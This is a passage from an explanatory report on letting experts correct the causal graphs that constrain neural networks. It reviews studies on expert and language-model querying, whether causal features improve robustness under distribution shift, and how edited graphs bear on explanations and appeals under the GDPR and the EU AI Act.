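Bonilla and colleagues tested the method on measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, using 853 observations and a published reference graph with 17 arrows. After 40 questions, the most probable graphs needed about 14 fewer changes to match the reference than at the start. Choosing questions by expected gain worked better than choosing them at random or asking about the most uncertain arrows.

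The method saved only a modest amount of expert time on this dataset, because 11 variables form just 55 pairs and 40 questions could cover almost three quarters of them. A second test used 50 genes, which form 1,225 pairs, and is closer to a situation where an expert needs help choosing which pairs to consider. All the methods got slightly worse at first, but after 100 questions this one clearly beat the alternatives. Simply asking about the most uncertain arrows gave worse results as the number of questions grew.

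In all these experiments, the expert was a simulation that drew on the reference graph. Bonilla and colleagues also made the simulated expert noisier, more reliable on some pairs than others, or biased towards one direction, and the method still did at least about as well as the alternatives. They prove that repeated questions eventually lead to the right graph, up to the equivalence class that the data determine. But the proof assumes that the expert's most likely answer is right for every pair. A physician who believes a wrong theory will tend to give the same wrong answer each time, so asking her again reinforces the error.

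The method is also designed to reduce uncertainty about the whole graph, which may not be what a lender needs. If the lender only predicts income, asking whether education affects marital status may greatly reduce that uncertainty without changing any decision. The lender could restrict the questions to arrows into income, because only their masks affect its predictions. The lender would also have to turn the final probabilities into permitted and forbidden arrows. A low cut-off, such as forbidding only arrows with a probability below 5%, would give the network some protection against the expert's mistakes.

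### Direct causes and chains

Questions about direct causes are harder than they sound because the answer can depend on which other variables are in the graph. A physician asked whether smoking causes breathlessness will correctly say yes. But in the Asia model smoking acts only through disease, so the graph should have no arrow from smoking to breathlessness. To decide whether that arrow belongs, she has to ask whether smoking would still affect breathlessness if every other variable in the graph were held fixed.

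Tench and Demeester built this difficulty into their simulated expert, which they consult when their eight algorithms disagree about whether two variables are connected. The expert approves the connection if the true graph contains an arrow or a longer chain between the two variables, so even a correct answer can leave a false arrow in the graph. They set the expert's accuracy at 70% on whether a causal connection exists and 90% on its direction.

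These results are averages over seven networks with 8 to 109 variables. Precision is the share of arrows in the resulting graph that are correct, recall is the share of true arrows that the graph contains, and F1 combines the two. A reversed arrow counts as half correct.

| Questions allowed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for every four variables | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| One for every two variables | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
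| One per variable | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Two per variable | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| No limit | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Asking the expert more questions found more true arrows but also let in more false ones, because once the questions run out, the method accepts only connections that a majority of the algorithms found, a stricter standard than the expert's approval. When the researchers replaced the expert with one who could recognise direct arrows, precision improved and recall stayed the same. This makes sense because both experts are equally likely to approve a true arrow, but only the second tends to reject a connection that runs through other variables.

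How much an unnecessary arrow matters depends on how the network uses the graph. With masking, an unnecessary arrow from smoking to breathlessness only allows the network to use smoking to predict breathlessness, and training may give smoking little weight. In a concept model, the arrow can undermine a correction. If a physician rules out all the relevant diseases, the arrow will still raise the patient's predicted breathlessness because he smokes.

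One remedy is to ask experts about order instead. A physician can reliably say that smoking comes before breathlessness without knowing every step in between, and this rules out an arrow from breathlessness to smoking. The data can then help decide whether smoking affects breathlessness directly. Lin and colleagues add that answers about order make some mistakes easier to spot. If an expert puts smoking before bronchitis, bronchitis before breathlessness, and breathlessness before smoking, at least one answer must be wrong.

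An answer about order tells us less about individual arrows, though. In the Adult data, it can remove the arrow from income to age. But an analyst who says only that household relationship comes before income hasn't said whether the network should use household relationship. Deciding that requires judging whether there is a direct effect, or what the lender should be allowed to consider.

### How people use causal diagrams

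Everything so far assumes that an expert who sees a diagram will read it correctly and change it only for good reasons. *How Causal Information Affects Decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) compared the actions people chose with and without an account of what causes what. The causal information improved choices in unfamiliar situations, such as invented ones, but sometimes worsened them in familiar areas such as health and personal finance.

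The researchers attribute this to prior beliefs. A person who already has a view about losing weight has to reconcile it with the diagram, and may become less confident in a sound intuition or combine the two badly. This is a concern for contestable networks, whose experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject. But most participants were not specialists, and their task was to use a diagram rather than correct one. A credit analyst who disagrees with an arrow is supposed to act on her prior beliefs. The finding doesn't show that experts would do this badly, but it is a reason to test how well they do it.

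A sensible precaution would be to ask the analyst for her views before showing her the extracted graph. She could then compare the two, and the modeller would have a record of which of her objections came from views she already held. If she sees the graph first, she may accept a plausible arrow that she would not have drawn herself. With 46 arrows to review, she may also stop looking after finding the obvious mistakes.

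Interactive editors have done well in user tests, but the tests did not measure whether people can tell if a causal graph's arrows are right. Outcome-Explorer, which Hoque and Mueller described in 2021, lets experts build a causal model and lets other users change its inputs to see how the effects spread along the arrows. In think-aloud sessions, three expert users found that it met their needs for explanation. A further 18 people without machine-learning expertise could understand how the model worked. This is evidence that people can follow a causal graph when they can experiment with it.

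D-BIAS, by Ghai and Mueller (2022), comes closer to letting people contest a graph. It shows a causal graph of a dataset and lets users delete or weaken arrows they consider unfair, such as one from sex to income. The system then generates an altered dataset and shows how the change affects measures of bias and accuracy. In a user study, participants rated this process higher than an automated one for trust, interpretability and accountability.

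Such ratings can't show whether the edits were correct. People may trust a system more because they have changed it, even if they made it worse. In a stronger test, researchers would plant known mistakes in an extracted graph and ask specialists to correct it. They would count how many mistakes and how many correct arrows each specialist removed, and check whether different specialists made the same changes. The planted mistakes should include arrows that look plausible, since almost anyone can reject an arrow from income to age.

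### Language models in place of experts

Language models can answer hundreds of questions about arrows at little cost, and several researchers use them as experts. Tench and Demeester report that language models performed roughly in line with their simulated expert on some benchmark networks, with about 70% accuracy on whether a causal connection exists and 90% on its direction. They cite earlier research in which language models judged directions well but had trouble distinguishing causation from correlation, which people also confuse.

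The pattern suggests using language models mainly to orient the arrows that an equivalence class leaves undirected, as De Felice and colleagues did when they built the graph for their concept models. The data then determine whether two variables are connected, and the language model is used only to choose the direction. Using a language model to determine which arrows exist is riskier, because at 70% accuracy it would be wrong about roughly 30 of every 100 doubtful connections.

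Benchmark scores may also overstate these models' ability. Asia and other standard networks appear in many textbooks and papers, so a language model may have learned their arrows from its training text. It cannot rely on that memory for a lender's own variables, with names such as "flag_7b". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Ensemble Agent*, warn that vague or misleading descriptions can lead a language model to make wrong causal claims, and that its answers may not match the data. Asking about every pair of variables also becomes slow as the number of variables grows.

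They propose giving the language model a smaller role. Several discovery algorithms run repeatedly on resampled data, and the system records how often each one finds a particular connection. If the average across algorithms is close to the acceptance threshold, the language model rates how much to trust each algorithm in this case, from 0 to 10. Suppose three algorithms find a connection in 90%, 50% and 10% of runs, for an average of 50%. If the language model rates them 8, 1 and 1, the weighted average rises to 78% and the connection goes into the graph.

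This limits the damage the language model can do. It can't add a connection that none of the algorithms found, and the weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest individual figures. Li and colleagues report that the system performed best overall on eight synthetic and real datasets. But the language model is also given the variables' descriptions and told which algorithms support the connection. If it favours an arrow, it can give high ratings to the algorithms that found it. In the example, its ratings could produce any result from 10% to 90%, so its preference for or against an arrow can still decide disputed cases.

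Asking a language model the same question several times does not produce independent expert opinions. Taking the most common of ten answers, as De Felice and colleagues did, reduces random variation but preserves any mistake that the model makes consistently. Different language models may also share mistakes, because they are trained on much of the same text. If that text repeats a popular but wrong theory, the models may all repeat it, and so may human experts who read the same sources.

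A lender can test a language model on its own data before relying on the model. It could ask the model about arrows whose direction is certain because one variable comes earlier, and about pairs of variables known to be unrelated, and compare the model's answers with those of its analysts. It could then swap the descriptions of two variables. If the model's answers follow the new descriptions even where the data clearly contradict them, its answers are based on the wording of the data dictionary, and the analysts should review any arrow that came only from the model.

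## Whether following the graph makes predictions more robust

If a lender trains its network in one state and then uses it in another, or keeps using it through a recession, the network will probably become less accurate because the new applicants differ from those in the training data. Many researchers expect a network that follows the right causal graph to lose less accuracy under such a distribution shift. If they are right, the lender has a reason to accept an analyst's corrections even when the corrections make predictions about its existing customers slightly worse.

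### The invariance argument

Each equation in a structural causal model (SCM) describes a separate mechanism, so one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Suppose education affects income, and income affects savings. If the government introduces a tax break for savers, people will save more at the same income, and a network that predicts income from savings will overestimate their incomes. The tax break doesn't change what employers pay educated workers, so a network that uses only education will predict income as accurately as before.

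The general claim is that the relationship between a target and its parents stays the same when any of the other variables change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, explain that this requires the data to include all of the target's parents, the equation for the target to be the same in the training and new domains, and the domains to differ only through interventions on the other variables. Hidden common causes of the parents and the target would also invalidate the argument.

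If all this holds, a predictor that uses the true equation for the target has the smallest worst-case error over all such interventions, however large. Another predictor may still have a smaller error for the particular change a lender faces.

### How large the change has to be

Let X₁ be education, Y income and X₂ savings, each measured in suitable units from its average. The noise terms N and M are independent of each other and of education:

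- X₁ has a variance of 1
- Y = X₁ + N, where N has a variance of 1
- X₂ = Y + M, where M has a variance of 1 in the training data

A lender that uses only education predicts an income of X₁. Its error is N, so its mean squared error is 1. A lender that also uses savings can calculate X₂ − X₁, which equals N + M. Half of that difference is the best estimate of N, so this lender predicts (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its error is (N − M)/2, and its mean squared error falls to 0.5.

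Now suppose that savings in a new state depend more on inheritance, so the variance of M rises to v. The second lender's error becomes (1 + v)/4:

| Variance of M in the new state | Education only | Education and savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.5 |

The causal predictor predicts better only if v exceeds 3. If the variance only doubles, a lender that dropped savings from its model still predicts less accurately than one that kept them, even though the relationship between savings and income has changed.

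Savings are even more useful if the effect of education itself changes. Suppose employers in the new state pay nothing extra for education, so Y = N, while v stays at 1. The lender that uses only education now has an error of 2, compared with 0.75 for the lender that also uses savings, because people's savings still reflect what they earn.

The invariance argument rules out such changes by assumption, but social scientists often see them. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

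### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

Nastl and Hardt tested the argument on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on others. In the diabetes task, for example, the groups differed by race.

They first sorted the features by their relationship to the target, using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may affect them in return. Some tasks also had anti-causal features, which the target affects.

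Nastl and Hardt classed four of the 25 features in the diabetes data as causal: education, sex, marital status and past smoking. The arguably causal set has 17 features. It adds obesity, diet and exercise, which are only arguably causal because a person may change them after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are among the six anti-causal features.

On all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy both inside and outside the training groups, within the margin of error. They also tended to lose less accuracy when tested on new groups, and on seven tasks their loss was significantly smaller than that of models that used causal features. The causal models lost less on only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because they had learned almost nothing and predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone.

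On all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new groups. According to the invariance argument, a modeller should leave anti-causal features out.

The causal sets may have been too small. For hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt counted only five of 7,491 features as causal, so they probably left out many real causes. The arguably causal sets, which had 1,445 features for that task, did much better. On 15 of the 16 tasks, accuracy fell about as much in new groups with arguably causal features as with all features.

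The researchers also checked whether a few misclassified features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the wider set, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Hardly any subset beat the full set in new groups. The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly, where dropping the skill being tested improved the predictions. That skill clearly affects the answer, so these exceptions don't support the causal argument either.

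### The narrow and the wide causal sets

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on eight of these datasets with five training methods. Group DRO tries to reduce the error in the worst-predicted training group. IRM looks for features whose relationship to the target is the same in every training group, and VREx penalises differences in error between groups. These are the average accuracies in new groups:

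| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Restricting a model to the features experts are sure about lowered accuracy by several percentage points with most methods. Restricting it to the wider set lowered accuracy very little, and the ordinary neural network did slightly better with that set than with every feature. Its accuracy also dropped less from the training groups to the new ones, by about 8 points instead of 10. These differences are small, and the figures are averages over five random choices of training settings, so they don't show that the wider set is better. But they suggest that an expert can remove features that are clearly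 not causes without making a neural network less robust.

The methods designed to find stable relationships did worse than ordinary boosted trees. Results on images are a little more encouraging. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 percentage points on three image datasets when tested on styles or sources of picture that were missing from training. IRM did no better than ordinary training on these datasets. The gains come from features that an algorithm learned, so they are not evidence that a graph corrected by an expert makes predictions more robust.

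### Why features that aren't causes can help

Nastl and Hardt conclude that real tabular data rarely meets the theory's assumptions, though they don't dispute the theory itself. The replies to their study mostly try to identify which assumption failed.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at the three datasets where the causal models had fallen furthest behind. Many of the supposedly causal features, including race and place of birth in the income data, were among those whose relationship to the target changed most. For many other features it hardly changed, so it isn't surprising that models did better with them. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or lacked data on hidden common causes.

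They support this with a simulation in which the causal predictor predicts better when the relationship between the target and the non-causal features reverses in the test data. But their equation computes the target from these "non-causal" features, which would make the features parents of the target in a structural causal model. The simulation therefore shows that a feature harms predictions when its relationship to the target reverses, whatever its place in the graph.

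This reply is a stronger defense of the theory than of its use in practice. Machlanski and colleagues fault the original study for not checking whether the causal features had stable relationships to the target. A lender entering a new state can't check that until it has outcomes for its new applicants. If people who consulted the research literature picked features whose relationships to the target were unstable, a credit analyst may do the same.

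Reddy and colleagues say features that are not causes can improve predictions because of hidden common causes. In data on who receives food stamps, for instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and eligibility. If those policies differ between states and the data don't record them, the relationship between income and food stamps will differ too. A non-causal feature can then help by serving as a proxy for the unrecorded policies.

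The smoking example illustrates this. Suppose a hospital has no data on smoking, and as before half of its patients smoke. Lung cancer then affects 7% of patients with bronchitis and 4.3% of the others. At a second hospital, only a fifth of patients smoke, but smoking has the same effects. The figures there are 4% and 2.1%:

| Patients at the second hospital | True cancer rate | Prediction using bronchitis | Prediction without bronchitis |
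|---|---|---|---|
| With bronchitis | 4% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Without bronchitis | 2.1% | 4.3% | 5.5% |

Both networks overestimate the risk, because neither accounts for the drop in smoking. But the network that uses bronchitis still ranks the patients correctly and has a lower mean squared error. If a physician deletes the false arrow from bronchitis to cancer, the graph becomes more accurate but the predictions get worse at both hospitals. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that a correlation that comes from a common cause can be highly stable if both of its causal links are natural processes that don't vary between places.

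The evidence that hidden common causes explain the benchmark results is weaker. Reddy and colleagues measured how much the data differed between groups and found several kinds of shift in all eight datasets. Hidden causes could produce that pattern, but so could changes in the target's own equation. For seven datasets, the estimates of the shift in the relationship between features and target also can't be right as they stand, although some shift may be present. They are about 2, but they measure how much the group reveals about a yes-or-no outcome once the features are known, which can't exceed one bit.

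### Knowing what will change

A causal graph doesn't show which effects will differ in a new place. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, therefore add to the graph a list of the variables whose equations change.

In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes, one of which is sun exposure, and two symptoms. A hospital trains it on one population and uses it on another, whose different skin tones change how one of the symptoms appears. A physician who knows this should remove that symptom from the inputs and keep the other. More generally, if there are no hidden common causes and the target's own equation stays the same, the modeller only has to remove any of the target's effects whose equations change, along with anything those effects influence.

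This restriction is much lighter than using causes alone. In Russo and Toni's partial graphs, the physician could apply it by drawing a two-way arrow between skin cancer and the stable symptom, which lets the network use the symptom to predict the disease.

If the expert doesn't know which symptoms will change, a few labelled records from the new hospital can help. Kostin and colleagues train candidate linear models on the old data, one for each set of features that might be stable and one using all the features. They also train a model on half of the new records and discard any candidate whose predictions differ too much from that model's. They use the other half to combine the remaining candidates, discard any that differ too much from the combination, and repeat these two steps until no more are discarded.

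The number of new records needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in error between the best candidate and its rivals. When the shift is large, the wrong model makes big errors, and records from a few patients are enough to rule it out. The models perform almost equally well when the shift is small, so a wrong choice adds little error, and Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably choose between them with fewer records. The guarantee applies to linear regression and requires a minimum number of new records, which grows with the number of features.

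Data from the new setting also help a modeller choose a network's size and training settings. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained models on eight tables with up to about ten million rows and tested most of them on later periods. When they chose neural networks by accuracy on rows from the training period, more training data improved predictions for that period but worsened predictions for the test data on several tasks. More training data generally maintained or improved test predictions when they chose the networks using data closer to the test conditions.

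Rubachev and colleagues didn't compare causal features with others, but their result is a reason for caution about any graph chosen by its accuracy on familiar data, such as one produced by Russo and Toni's automatic choice of threshold. It also limits the conclusions that can be drawn from Nastl and Hardt's study, which selected models in the same way. The harm in Rubachev's tests began at around a million rows, so a lender with far more data than that can't assume its best model for current customers will be the best for new ones.

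### What a missing arrow costs

The equations behind the skin cancer example can also show what happens when an expert gets the graph wrong. Each cause has a variance of 1, the target is the sum of the two causes and a noise term, and each symptom is the target plus its own noise. At the new hospital, the averages of both causes rise by t, and so does the average of the unstable symptom's noise term. These are the mean squared errors of linear models trained at the old hospital. The errors for models with only one cause are calculated from the same equations:

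| Features the graph allows | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes and both symptoms | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One cause and the stable symptom | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.67 |
| One cause | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

If an expert wrongly permits the unstable symptom, the error rises from 0.50 to 1.33 at the largest shift but falls at the smaller ones. If an expert keeps only causes and overlooks one of them, the error rises from 1 to 11. The model's inputs contain no information about the overlooked cause, so its predictions can't adjust when that cause changes.

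When one cause is missing, keeping the stable symptom reduces the error at t = 3 from 11 to 1.67, because the symptom reflects the disease whatever caused it. A graph that allows only causes therefore depends heavily on the expert having found all of them.

An algorithm can make the same mistake. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) looks for sets of features whose relationship to the target is stable across several training sites, then keeps only the features that appear in every such set. If the training sites differ only in the first cause, ICP returns that cause alone, and the resulting model is the worst in the table. On real data, ICP often returns no features. Nastl and Hardt could run it on six tasks, and it identified a cause in only one.

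These drawbacks suggest treating the two kinds of correction differently. An analyst who is unsure whether a feature is a cause should usually leave it in, since training can give it a small weight if it isn't useful. She should remove it for robustness only if she has reason to think its relationship to the target will change, for example because of a new tax rule or a different scanner. She may have other reasons to remove it, for instance that the lender should not be using it.

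### Evidence from medicine

Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025) argue that medical AI often fails at new hospitals partly because it learns correlations instead of causal mechanisms, and that causal methods could make it more reliable. Their paper, *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, reviews methods that combine causal models with graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a network such as interacting proteins or connected brain regions.

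Not all of their examples of failure support that remedy. One system that screened for diabetic eye disease worked well in the laboratory but rejected many images from community clinics, where the lighting and camera settings differed. A correct graph of the disease wouldn't have helped, because the system couldn't read the images. Training on images from more clinics would be a more direct solution.

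A well-known pneumonia study is a better case for expert review. Its models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. These patients died less often because the hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home could have discharged the people who most needed treatment.

Even here, deleting an arrow is not enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and that asthma would raise this to 15% under ordinary care, but aggressive treatment reduces it to 6%. A network trained on the hospital's records predicts 6% for asthma patients. If a physician masks asthma, the network predicts a little under 10% for everyone, which is closer to the true risk for asthma patients under ordinary care but still too low. To get 15%, she has to supply the effect of asthma herself or add treatment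 to the graph. Adding treatment helps only if some asthma patients in the records received ordinary care, since otherwise the data can't separate the effect of asthma from that of treatment.

Nastl and Hardt also mention predicting pneumonia deaths as a problem where causal methods may prove useful. In that case, a physician knows that treatment will be different where the hospital wants to use the model, which the data don't show. In most of the 16 benchmark tasks, nobody had comparable knowledge of what would change.

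Mesinovic and colleagues warn of "causal-washing", in which researchers describe a method in causal terms without rigorous evidence. They propose a tiered framework for causal claims that separates architectures merely inspired by causal ideas from validated discoveries. They would treat biological networks as candidate causal structures until interventions confirm them. By that standard, a neural network that follows a physician's graph is causally inspired, and its accuracy at the hospital where she helped build it doesn't validate the graph's arrows.

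Accuracy at hospitals where the network wasn't trained would be better evidence of robustness. The gains in predicting blood glucose came from a simulator, and the patients in the test of causal steering came from a single Swiss centre, so neither result establishes whether a causal graph helps a network at a new hospital. To test this directly, researchers could train three versions of the same network at one hospital, one with the physicians' graph, one with a random graph of the same size and one with no graph. They would then test all three, without retraining, at other hospitals and on patients from later years. The physicians should say beforehand which relationships they expect to change, because otherwise a good result could come from removing features that happened to be unstable.

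### Noise and falsified inputs

Robustness to a new population is different from robustness to measurement errors or to people who deliberately alter the inputs. In *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024) define resistance to manipulation and performance in new settings separately, but argue that selecting causal features can improve both. They count the target's children and the children's other parents as causal features. In the income example, these would include savings, the feature that fails when v is large, so the invariance argument doesn't support selecting features by their definition.

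The same example shows that a predictor can resist one kind of change and not another. Suppose the lender's records of education and savings both acquire independent random errors with variance w. The error of the causal predictor, which uses only education, rises from 1 to 1 + w, while the error of the predictor that uses both rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + w/2. The causal predictor's error is twice as large at every level of noise because it relies on one measurement, while the other predictor averages two.

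Neither result depends on whether the graph's arrows are right. Relying on several inputs protects a network against noise, and so do small slopes. A mask that removes inputs can make the network rely more on those that remain. Russo and Toni's test with added columns of random numbers doesn't address this, because it put no errors into the relevant features.

Predicting income from its causes protects a lender against applicants who deliberately change an effect of income, such as savings, to look better. An applicant might borrow money from a relative and leave it in her savings account for a month. Her income is the same, but the lender that uses savings now predicts a higher one. The lender that uses only education makes the same prediction as before. If she gains more education, her predicted income rises, and in the causal model her actual income tends to rise too.

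Following the graph doesn't protect the lender against applicants who lie. If an applicant overstates her education by one unit, the causal prediction rises by one unit, while the prediction that also uses her savings rises by only half a unit. The lender therefore needs to verify applicants' education more carefully if it has removed the other evidence about their incomes.

For models that read images, an attacker can also alter the pixels. A graph of concepts gives no protection against this, because the encoder processes the image before the model uses the graph. If a small change to an X-ray makes the encoder label a smoker as a non-smoker, a causal concept model will also lower its predictions for bronchitis and lung cancer, because the error spreads along the same arrows that let a physician correct several concepts at once. A flat model would not change those predictions.

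## Whether an editable graph makes decisions accountable

An approved causal graph may be useful to a lender even if it doesn't improve predictions. A regulator, an auditor or a refused applicant may ask which facts the lender's network can use and who decided that it should use them. The lender can list the inputs to an ordinary network but can't easily say which of them matter or why. A masked network and a record of the experts' edits would let the lender answer part of the question with evidence.

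### What an approved graph can prove

Suppose an applicant alleges that the lender counted her native country against her. If the analysts removed the arrow from native country to the prediction and the modeller injected the corrected graph, the lender can retrieve the version of the network that scored her and show that every corresponding first-layer weight is zero. An auditor can check this independently by changing the country on a thousand applications and confirming that no score changes.

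The record of edits adds to this technical evidence by showing who changed the graph and why. A useful entry would list the arrow, the person who challenged it, her grounds, the person who approved the change, and its effect on accuracy and on different groups of applicants. It should also include the objections that the panel rejected, since experts often disagree. A manager who approved an arrow from household relationship to income could not later claim that the network had learned it without human input. A new analyst can also look up why the network does not use a variable.

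This evidence is reliable only to the extent that the approved graph can be linked to the network in use, so the lender has to inject the graph into the network and keep every version of the weights. Even then, other features can act as proxies for a forbidden one.

### What a refused applicant needs

The opposing argument is that an expert's graph does not by itself give someone refused a loan what she needs to contest the decision: reasons that apply to her, a procedure for answering them, and a remedy if she is right. The graph lists the variables that the network may use for everyone, but not which of them led to her refusal. It also gives her nobody to write to, no deadline for a reply and no way to submit a corrected payslip. If analysts find a fault in the graph and retrain the network, her refusal still stands until somebody reopens her case.

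People who contest a decision want mistakes corrected, but they also want the decision-maker to hear them. A panel of credit analysts can correct some mistakes without speaking to an applicant, but it can't satisfy her wish to be heard by acting on her behalf.

Defenders of graph editing can reply that reversing one refusal leaves the same fault in place for everyone who doesn't appeal. This is a good reason to have both expert corrections and appeals, but it doesn't show that a lender with a good graph can do without appeals.

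There is little evidence about how people fare when AI contributes to decisions about them. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI in the UK justice system and found many that measured efficiency and task performance, but none that examined how an AI-assisted process affected the individuals whose cases it sorted, advised on or decided.

### What European law requires

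The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or if the applicant explicitly consents. Article 22(3) then gives the applicant at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

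In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on the information such a person can demand. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

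The EU's AI Act adds requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, but not a right to a different decision. This right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a human makes the final decision using the system's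 output.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). From 2 December 2027, Article 14 will apply to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 it will also apply to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, which has a general start date of 2 August 2026, so it appears to apply already. But a lender might argue that the right has no practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems also apply.

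A causal graph could help a lender meet each of these requirements, but it would not be enough for any of them:

| Provision | What a graph could help to show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Which variables the network could use directly when it scored the applicant | That a person with authority to change the decision heard her and reconsidered it |
| Case C-203/22 | Which kinds of data the lender treats as relevant, and why | How her own data led to the result, unless the lender adds calculations for her case |
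| AI Act, Article 14 | That overseers have information about some of the system's limits | That they notice its errors and can override or stop it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | What the system could take into account | How much weight the lender gave the system's output, and its main reasons for refusing her |

### Finding the causes of one prediction

To explain an individual result, a lender has to apply the graph's arrows to the applicant's own data. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives a method for this, based on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation. A set of features is an actual cause of a prediction if changing those features would change the prediction and changing only some of them would not. When testing a change, the method may hold some other features at their actual values,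 while the rest adjust according to the equations of a structural causal model.

Their example is a loan applicant with a high income, high expenses, negative cash flow and no guarantor. The network gives her a risk score of 0.66, and the bank classes anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk. If her expenses were not high, the score would be 0.41, so high expenses are one cause. Negative cash flow is another, but only if the search holds fixed whether the bank has unsecured exposure to her. A method that stopped at the first cause would leave out the second, and the applicant might have a good answer to only one of them.

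Strobel and colleagues also applied the method to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food assistance in the United States. Officials recheck a small sample of cases for mistakes, and a network could help them choose which cases to recheck. The researchers trained a network to predict whether a recheck would find an error, and asked why it flagged particular households.

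The causal structure came from the federal regulation on eligibility. Ten yes-or-no variables came from the records, such as whether the household has an elderly member. Ten more followed from these by definition, such as whether it has an elderly or disabled member. If all twenty are treated as independent, an explanation could suggest an impossible change, such as switching "elderly or disabled member" to "no" while the record still lists an elderly member.

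Ignoring the causal structure raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50. Of the 1,118 causes found this way, 14.9% were spurious, because the prediction no longer changed once the dependent variables had adjusted. Another 14.8% exactly matched a cause found with the structure. The rest changed the prediction but included more features than necessary.

The study is small, because the flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles. The network was also a weak predictor. Its accuracy was 62.8%, while always predicting no error would have been 60.3% accurate. A household could therefore receive an exact explanation of an unreliable prediction. Strobel and colleagues warn that a fuller model of the regulation or a better network could change the share of spurious causes.

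The regulation also made the graph unusually easy to justify, since half of its variables are true by definition, while a lender's graph of what makes people repay their loans contains claims about the world that may be wrong. Twenty-three causes are still too many for an applicant to take in, and only about a third of them consist of a single feature. Somebody would therefore have to choose which causes to report, and could choose the ones hardest to dispute.

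### Advice when the graph is uncertain

A refused applicant may prefer to accept the decision and ask what she would have to change to get the loan. Researchers call such a change recourse. To recommend a change, the lender has to predict its effects, and that prediction depends on the direction of the arrows in the graph.

An example with invented figures shows the problem. Suppose the lender approves people whose savings exceed their debts by at least $6,000, and an applicant has $4,000 in savings and $6,000 in debts. In graph A, each extra dollar of savings reduces her debts by a dollar. In graph B, each dollar she pays off adds a dollar to her savings:

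| Advice | Result under graph A | Result under graph B |
|---|---|---|
| Add $4,000 to savings | Approved | Refused |
| Pay off $4,000 of debt | Refused | Approved |
| Do both | Approved | Approved |

If both graphs fit the lender's data, only the last piece of advice is safe, and it requires twice as much from her. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) use a similar mortgage example in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* and propose two ways to search for advice. The strict method looks for the least demanding action that works under every graph in an equivalence class. The relaxed method accepts an action that works under a chosen share of the graphs.

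In one simulation with 20 variables and 20 possible graphs, they compared the strict search with a relaxed one that required success under 80% of the graphs:

| For 1,000 simulated people | Strict search | Relaxed search |
|---|---|---|
| Received advice | 341 | 436 |
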